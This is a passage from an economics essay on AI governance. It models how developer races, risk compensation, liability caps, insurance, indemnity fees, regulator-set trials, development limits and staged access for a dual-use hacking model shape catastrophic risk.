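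Faster news can also do harm when the firms don't trust each other. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational, and otherwise expects it to race forever. With the same parameters, if news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because the wait for proof that the rival has stopped is short enough that each firm prefers to wait, so neither stops. Below about 0.6 years, stopping first becomes worthwhile again because the firm can expect a rational rival to follow quickly.

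In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that pacing, in which firms hold back their development, is harder to sustain if a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden for a time before deployment. They also find that firms can only race when disaster risk is low, can only pace themselves when it is high, and may do either in between. Good news about safety could therefore lead firms to race when they had been holding back for fear of disaster.

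*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to separate two reasons that labs race. They are competing for a prize, and each of N labs counts only one Nth of the danger it creates. In the paper's calibrated example, removing the contest leaves a 12% chance of catastrophe. If the contest remains but every lab counts its danger in full, the chance is 33%. The contest alone accounts for about 39% of the gap in risk between racing and full coordination. The figures depend on the calibration, but they suggest that making developers pay for all the harm they cause would reduce the danger from a race but not eliminate it.

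### When a safer system leads to a bigger one

News about safety can raise total risk even without a rival. In the example with the ceiling, suppose researchers halve the risk at every level of technology. Two firms acting together would then continue for 2.7 years instead of 1.0, and the chance of disaster would rise from 22% to 39%. At the competitive ceiling, the chance would rise from 78% to 83%.

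Economists call this risk compensation. In the best-known example, Peltzman (1975) argued that American drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell works out when the response should be large enough to cancel or even reverse the safety improvement.

He considers one developer that chooses the capability, C, of the system it deploys. If S is the amount of safety work, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so capability raises the risk and safety work lowers it. The developer's payoff is C + k if there is no catastrophe and 0 if there is one, so k is what it would lose in a catastrophe even if it had deployed nothing.

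The developer does best by setting C = S − k, or by not deploying if S is less than k. If it deploys, it avoids catastrophe with probability e^(−1 + k/S).

| Safety work, S | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if k = 1 | If k = 0 | If k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 61% | 37% | 22% |
| 4 | 47% | 37% | 29% |

If k is positive, the developer would rather have no AI than a catastrophe, and safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. When S is 1, the developer deploys nothing because the danger outweighs the benefit, but raising S to 2 makes deployment worthwhile, which brings some risk. If k is zero, the developer uses the whole safety improvement to deploy something more capable, and the risk stays the same. If k is negative, the developer would rather have a catastrophe than no AI, and safety work makes a catastrophe less likely.

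Trammell compares safety work to an invention that makes carrots cheaper. The developer wants both capability and survival, and in this model safety work reduces the added risk to survival from making a system more capable. Work that mainly made less capable systems safer would instead give the developer less reason to build a more capable one.

Another assumption in the model is that more capability is always worth having. If capability above C = 3 has no extra value, a developer with k = 1 reaches that limit when S is 4. Further safety work then reduces the danger, and at S = 8 the chance of avoiding catastrophe is back up to 69%. Aviation followed this pattern. Few people died in the first airplanes because people flew so little, and then better airplanes brought more flying and more crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers had little to gain from more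 reckless flying.

Limited liability affects k, because a developer that had to pay A after a catastrophe would act as though k were larger by A. A lower liability cap makes the system more dangerous at every level of safety work, as each row of the table shows. But it also makes safety work less likely to backfire, since a developer that would lose little in a catastrophe is already taking the risk. Similarly, in the launch model, a test could do more good when the firm paid for less of the harm.

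Risk compensation can happen without limited liability. A developer that would bear every loss might still respond to safety work by accepting a higher chance of catastrophe in return for greater benefits, and society would then be better off. Safety work leaves society worse off only if other people lose more from a catastrophe, or gain less from the extra capability, than the developer takes into account.

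### What a reassuring evaluation does

A developer may respond in the same way to safety work and to an evaluation, even though safety work changes the real danger and an evaluation changes only what the developer believes about it. Suppose k is 1 and an evaluation will reveal whether the system is fragile or robust, which are equally likely. A robust system has four times as much effective safety work behind it as a fragile one. Society's payoff is C + 10 without a catastrophe and 0 with one, so society has ten times as much to lose as the developer.

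| | Capability deployed without the evaluation | Capability deployed with it | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Society's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S is 0.5 or 2 | 0 | 0 if fragile, 1 if robust | 100% → 80% | 10 → 8.3 |
| S is 1 or 4 | 1.1 | 0 if fragile, 3 if robust | 55% → 74% | 6.1 → 8.1 |

The developer gains from the evaluation in both rows, but society gains only in the second, where the developer would have gone ahead without it. This matches the launch model, except that in the second row a good result also makes the developer deploy almost three times as much capability. These figures are calculated from Trammell's formula and are not in his notes.

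False reassurance is worse. If S is really 2 but the developer believes it is 4, it deploys a capability of 3 instead of 1, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 61% to 22%. An evaluation that corrects this mistake reduces the danger, and Trammell recommends evaluations for cases where a developer thinks its system is safer than it is.

He doesn't claim to know how strong risk compensation is in AI. Some studies of stock-car racing have found a large effect, but many studies in other fields have found little or none, perhaps partly because people take time to adjust and a short study would miss their response. Safety measures usually seem to do some good. He suggests that training models with human feedback, which makes them more reliable, may already have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable ones.

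A reader of the notes objected that compensation matters only if safety concerns are holding developers back a good deal, and doubted that they were. Trammell largely agreed, but thought there was a good chance this would change. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both withheld or restricted models they considered too dangerous. A developer that has withheld a finished model can respond to a reassuring result by releasing the model immediately.

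## Which rules make better information reduce harm?

Lawmakers who want a firm with limited liability to reduce harm when it learns more about its risks can make it pay for more of the harm it causes, charge it for risk before any harm occurs, or let a regulator decide what it may release. These rules differ in how well they work when the firm can hide a bad test result or avoid testing.

### How high does the cap have to be?

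When the hesitant firm from the launch model gets the better test result, a risk of 0.05, it launches, which costs society 40. Raising its liability cap from 100 to 200 is enough to prevent this, even though the harm is 1,000. The firm would then expect to pay 10, the same as its gain from launching, so even the better result would give it no reason to launch.

In general, a test cannot prompt a launch if the cap is at least b divided by the lowest risk estimate the test can produce. This threshold does not depend on the size of the harm, so a cap of 200 would stop the hesitant firm from launching even if an accident caused harm of 100,000. The table shows how different caps affect the hesitant firm and the eager one, whose test gives a risk estimate of 0.05 or 0.13.

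| Liability cap | Hesitant firm: society's expected gain, without → with test | Eager firm: society's expected gain, without → with test |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | −110 → −20 | −80 → −80 |
| 100 | 0 → −20 | −80 → −20 |
| 150 | 0 → −20 | 0 → −20 |
| 200 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Raising the cap from 100 to 150 turns the eager firm's test from a benefit into a danger, because the firm no longer plans to launch without the test. The higher cap still leaves society no worse off. For any given test, it can only prevent launches above the firm's new cut-off, and society would reject all of those as long as the firm's cut-off stays above society's.

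Some tests still harm society with a cap of 200. If a test never flags safe products, society loses from it under a cap of 100 when it catches between about 18.5% and 92.6% of dangerous ones. With a cap of 200, this harmful range shrinks to between 61% and 92.6%, and the worst loss falls from 88 to 37. With a cap of 500, the range starts at 85% and the worst loss is 9. Only a cap equal to the full harm eliminates the range, so a firm with better tests needs a higher cap.

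This rule works even if the firm keeps its test results secret, because the firm uses them in its own decision. If it pays for all the harm under strict liability, it also has no reason to avoid tests. Lawmakers need a rough idea of the possible harm and need to make sure that the firm has the money to pay for it. Shipowners responded to higher liability by moving tankers into companies with few assets. No AI developer could pay for the largest catastrophes.

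### What happened when caps changed

In 2001, Texas required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance against damage they could not afford to pay for. According to UCSD's *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*, small firms, often with only one or a few wells each, operate many of the industry's wells, and the usual damage is contaminated groundwater.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used state records to compare how small and large drillers responded to the change, and found the pattern that the judgment-proof model predicts. Small firms caused much less environmental damage and produced less oil and gas. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. The rest was expensive to extract, and its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit.

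Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a change in the opposite direction, a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling that made it harder to make a parent company pay for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Courts in some parts of the country already applied a similar standard, so the ruling gave new protection only to parents elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared the two groups and found that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection. Emissions seem to have risen because the subsidiaries invested less in pollution control, rather than because they produced more.

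The two studies are the best evidence that the cap itself affects how much harm firms do. A court ruling or a new insurance law changes what a firm can lose without making it poorer, whereas the falls in oil prices that Gilje studied did make firms poorer. But neither study varied what the firms knew about their risks, so they support the launch model's prediction about the cap but don't test its prediction about information.

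### Insurance works if the insurer sees the test

Under the Texas law, insurers also based a driller's premium on its ability to cover environmental costs and its record of safe operation, according to the American Economic Association's summary of Boomhower's paper. A firm with a bad safety record therefore paid more even if it never had another accident.

Compulsory insurance that covers all the harm lowers the firm's cut-off to society's only if the premium reflects the firm's latest risk estimate. If the premium doesn't depend on the test result, insurance can make the firm's decisions worse. Suppose a product is worth 10 to the firm and to society, an accident causes harm of 1,000, and a test shows that the risk is 0.15 for one product in 20 and 0.001 for the rest. The average risk is 0.00845, so an insurer that cannot see the results charges 8.45 for every product.

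| Rule | After a result of 0.001 | After a result of 0.15 | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, firm pays up to 100 | Launches | Withdraws | 8.55 |
| Full insurance at 8.45 for every product | Launches | Launches | 1.55 |
| Full insurance at 1 or 150, depending on the result | Launches | Withdraws | 8.55 |

Without insurance, the firm withdraws the dangerous product because accidents would cost it 15 on average. Full insurance at a single price removes that cost, so the test becomes worthless to the firm. A policy that makes the firm pay the first 100 of any loss would restore its reason to withdraw the product.

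The firm will show the insurer a good result, but it may hide a bad one or claim that it never ran a test. The insurer can therefore charge the high premium to any firm that doesn't provide a result. The insurer also has to know how many tests the firm ran, because otherwise the firm can repeat a test until it gets the result it wants. The regulator has an easier job, since it only has to check that the firm has a policy and that the insurer can pay. Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about cyber insurers apply here, because insurers that price by revenue or industry come close to charging everyone the same.

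### Charging for catastrophes that no insurer will cover

Private insurers will not cover the largest losses, so Trout proposed in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that the government cover them. Every developer would have to join the scheme and pay an indemnity fee based on its risk. In the launch model, the right fee is q(H − A), the average harm that the firm would leave unpaid. At a risk of 0.05, the hesitant firm would owe a fee of 45 and expect to pay another 5 in liability, for a total of 50 against a gain of 10. Firms would pay the fee while they still had money, which avoids the judgment-proof problem.

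Someone still has to estimate q for an accident that has never happened. Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own, and pay them using Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that prove more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, experts then earn the most by answering honestly, even when nobody can check their answers. But a developer's employees also gain if the fee is low, and they may know things that the other experts don't. Suppose the survey estimates the hesitant firm's risk at 0.005, but the firm's own secret test shows 0.05. The fee is then only 4.5, and the firm launches for an expected profit of 0.5. The scheme therefore needs access to the developer's results, or experts who can judge the risk without them.

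Courts could instead make firms pay extra for small accidents that could have been catastrophes. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that developers of the most advanced AI should face strict liability, like people who use dynamite or keep tigers. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he also proposes punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) for harm that reveals a risk of something much worse.

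Suppose a product is ten times as likely to cause a near miss as a catastrophe. A near miss causes harm of 5, and a catastrophe causes harm of 1,000. The firm can pay only 100, so it would leave 900 of the catastrophe's harm unpaid. If courts add 90 to the damages for each near miss, the firm's expected payments equal the full expected harm, although it never pays more than 100 for one accident. Courts don't need to see the firm's tests, because the firm responds to its own secret information.

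Courts need to know how often near misses occur compared with catastrophes. With only two near misses for every catastrophe, the extra damages would have to be 450, which the firm couldn't pay. If a catastrophe came without warning, courts would have no near miss to punish beforehand. Firms would also have more reason to hide near misses. The award in the example is 18 times the victim's loss, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional.

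In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Ben Gil Friedman proposes making the other leading developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot. If nine rivals had 100 each, victims of the hesitant firm could collect the full 1,000. But the firm would still pay only 100, so its cut-off would remain 0.1. The rule works only if the rivals restrain the firm. At a risk of 0.05, a launch would on average earn the firm 5 and cost its rivals 45, so they would have good reason to demand its test results and set common standards.

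They would also need the power to act on what they found. A developer could refuse to show its results, and competition law may limit what rivals can agree on. Rivals with a veto could also block a safe product that threatened their sales. This rule would leave much of the monitoring to the industry, so the government would need to know less about the danger than under Trout's rule. The combined wealth of the developers would still cap what victims could collect.

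### A regulator who decides after a trial

If a regulator with society's interests decides on every launch, Blackwell's theorem applies to society's payoff, so free information that reaches the regulator cannot make society worse off on average. This holds even if the firm chooses the test, as long as it reports the result honestly. The product team could steer the hesitant firm's board into a harmful launch, but it could persuade a regulator only by getting the risk estimate down to society's cut-off of 0.01, where a launch no longer harms society on average.

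Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study how such a regulator should collect its information. A developer sells an AI system to households over two periods, and each new user increases the harm to everyone else. Nobody knows how large that harm is, and developers are more optimistic about it than the regulator. In the first period, the developer can release the system to µ users in a limited trial. The trial produces evidence with probability (µ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed to guarantee evidence and α is between 0 and 1. Everyone sees the evidence before the second period.

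A larger trial makes learning more likely but does more harm in the meantime. The best size depends on Λ, the expected future benefit of learning divided by the present cost of adding one user to the trial. If α is 0.5 and κ is the whole population, the best size is (0.5Λ)² of the population. A regulator whose Λ is 0.4 would want to include 4% of people. A developer ignores most of the harm and is more optimistic, so its Λ is higher. If its Λ is 1, it would want to include 25%.

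Making developers pay for harm after it occurs would solve the problem if they agreed with the regulator about the danger. Optimistic developers underestimate what they will have to pay, so they still release too much. The regulator could charge the expected harm in advance and add a correction for each developer's optimism, but it cannot observe what developers believe, and they would all claim to be pessimists to get a smaller correction.

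Guerreiro and colleagues prove that the regulator can avoid this difficulty by limiting the number of users directly. The regulator either permits immediate release or caps the trial at the largest size it would choose itself, then approves or withdraws the system once the evidence is in. Every developer wants at least as many users as the limit allows, so the regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic any of them is. The limit also works when liability is limited, because it doesn't depend on what the developer can pay. A charge in advance works less well in that case, because once it has taken all the revenue from a trial, the developer has little more to lose by adding users and makes the trial too large.

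Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, called Project Glasswing, as an example of the trials they have in mind. But Anthropic set the limits of that trial itself, and in the paper's solution the regulator sets them.

An approval rule fails if the firm can hide evidence from the regulator. Suppose the hesitant firm submits a test that catches 95% of dangerous products. If the firm runs the test once and the product passes, the risk falls to 0.7%, so the regulator approves, and society gains 2.9 on average. If the firm can secretly run the test three times and submit any pass, about 14% of dangerous products get through, assuming each miss is independent. The real risk after a pass is 1.9%, and society loses 8.1 on average. The regulator therefore needs to run the trial itself or have a complete record of the firm's tests. It also needs its own estimate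 of the harm. If the firm avoids testing, the regulator can hold the product back or order a trial.

### Is approval enough by itself?

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) reached a less favorable conclusion about approval in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, which used an earlier version of the model. In that version, the developer also chooses how novel its system will be. More novel systems are more useful, but their risks are more uncertain. A regulator can reject the systems that turn out worst, but the approved ones may still do some harm, and a developer that doesn't pay for that harm builds systems that are too novel.

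For example, suppose a modest system would bring benefits of 10 and cause harm of 4. An ambitious system has a 50% chance of turning out too harmful to approve. If approved, it would bring benefits of 24 and cause harm of 14. The developer collects all the benefits and pays for none of the harm, so it expects 12 from the ambitious system and 10 from the modest one. The expected net benefit to society is 5 from the ambitious system and 6 from the modest one. If the developer had to pay for the harm caused by approved systems, it would choose the modest one.

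If testing is compulsory but developers aren't liable for harm, a developer that learns its system is harmful will still release it unless its own share of the harm exceeds its profit. Guerreiro and colleagues found that combining compulsory testing with liability came close to the best outcome, even when a developer could never owe more than its revenue. The combination fell short only when immediate release would have been better than a trial, and that loss is small if the trial is short compared with the system's useful life. It also wouldn't require developers to get approval.

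That result depends on a perfect test. Suppose each user pays 10 and may cause harm of either 0 or 60 to other people. A developer that knows the harm will be 60 expects to lose all of its revenue, so it gains nothing by selling. If a test leaves a 20% chance that the harm will be 60, the developer expects to pay only 2 and keep 8, so it sells even though the average harm of 12 exceeds the 10 that each user pays. In the 2026 version, some uncertainty always remains after the trial, and Guerreiro and colleagues find that capped liability no longer leads to the right decision in either period.

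The newer model is the better guide to current AI evaluations, which leave much uncertain, but it omits the developer's choice of what to build. Together, the two versions suggest that a regulator should control release and that developers should also pay for harm from approved systems. No one has proved this in a single model that combines imperfect tests, limited liability and the developer's choice of how novel a system to build.

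### Limits that hold whatever the firm learns

A regulator may not know what a firm knows, how quickly it is learning or how hard it has looked for information. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule whose worst-case result is best for society. In their model, a firm learns privately as it develops a technology that nobody can later undo, and it usually wants to develop the technology further than the regulator does.

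The proposed rule combines a fixed fee for starting development with a hard limit on how far it may go. Below the limit, the firm pays nothing extra for continuing, so the rule doesn't distort how it responds to news. Because the firm is more eager to continue than society is, society also wants it to stop whenever the firm does. At the limit, the firm must stop, however good the news is.

The limit protects society from what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the news is good enough for the firm to continue but not for society to want it to. The hesitant firm is in this position after a result of 0.05. A tax that rises steadily with development can't rule out weak optimism. In the worst case, the firm keeps developing because no disaster has happened yet, and society's losses can be arbitrarily large.

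The same kind of rule remains best if the firm decides how much to learn and the regulator doesn't know what learning costs. The rule therefore works whether the firm hides information or avoids it. The regulator should adjust the limit in response to its own evidence, but not in response to the firm's assurances.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the idea to technologies that people learn about both by using them and by waiting. Some side effects appear only when many people use a system, and others only after enough time has passed. The regulator announces a limit on how far the technology may expand by each date and revises later limits as its own evidence comes in. It sets the limits by working out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own current and future information.

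They prove that under this rule society does at least as well as if the regulator had been in control, whatever else the firm learns. The firm can depart from the regulator's path only by going more slowly, which it does when it has bad news or wants to wait for more information. Society gains from its caution in either case. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this is also the only rule that both has the best worst-case guarantee and never gives a regulator reason to abandon it halfway.

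In the launch model, such a limit means that a firm's private information can lead it to withdraw a product but not to launch one. A regulator with no evidence of its own would forbid the hesitant firm's product, which has an average risk of 0.12, so the firm's test could do no harm. The regulator would permit the product from the insurance example, which has an average risk of 0.00845. The firm could then use its test to withdraw the dangerous version, raising society's expected gain from 1.55 to 8.55.

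If the hesitant firm had a perfect test that the regulator couldn't check, the limit that provides the guarantee would also stop the good launches, and society would lose an expected gain of 8.8. A regulator that can verify the firm's evidence does better by using it.

The regulator must also be able to see how far the technology has spread and stop it at the limit, which is easier for sales to the public than for development inside a company. The regulator needs its own estimate of the possible benefits and harms, since a badly mistaken estimate would make the limit too loose or too strict. The proof covers firms that are more eager than society, so it doesn't apply to an overcautious vaccine maker.

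### Giving defenders a head start

A regulator can also decide who gets a technology first. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) considers an AI model that can find unknown flaws in a bank's software. An attacker needs only one flaw to break in. If the bank gets the model first, it can find and repair some of the flaws before an attack begins.

Here more liability leads the bank to make more repairs during that head start, but an attacker who expects this has reason to hurry. The extra spending on defense can then exceed the harm it prevents, so it may be best to make the bank liable for only part of the damage. If the head start is longer, the best level of liability is the same or higher, because the bank can prepare while the attacker is still locked out. With a long enough head start, full liability is best in Gans's main case, where few flaws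 are exposed at the outset.

Delay also keeps the model from other people who would benefit from it. When wide access is worth more, a shorter head start and weaker liability may be better. Depending on the size of these losses, the best policy may be to withhold the model, release it in stages or release it to everyone at once. Staged release is the best policy in more cases when tools make searching more productive, but such tools don't necessarily justify a longer head start.

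This policy addresses a problem that the launch model leaves out, which is that information about flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. A bank that doesn't look for flaws wastes its head start, and liability gives it a reason to look. But the policy works only if the developer or regulator recognizes the AI model's hacking ability before release and can tell defenders from attackers. If a developer hides a test result that shows this ability, or never runs the test, neither the regulator nor the bank will know that the bank needs a head start.
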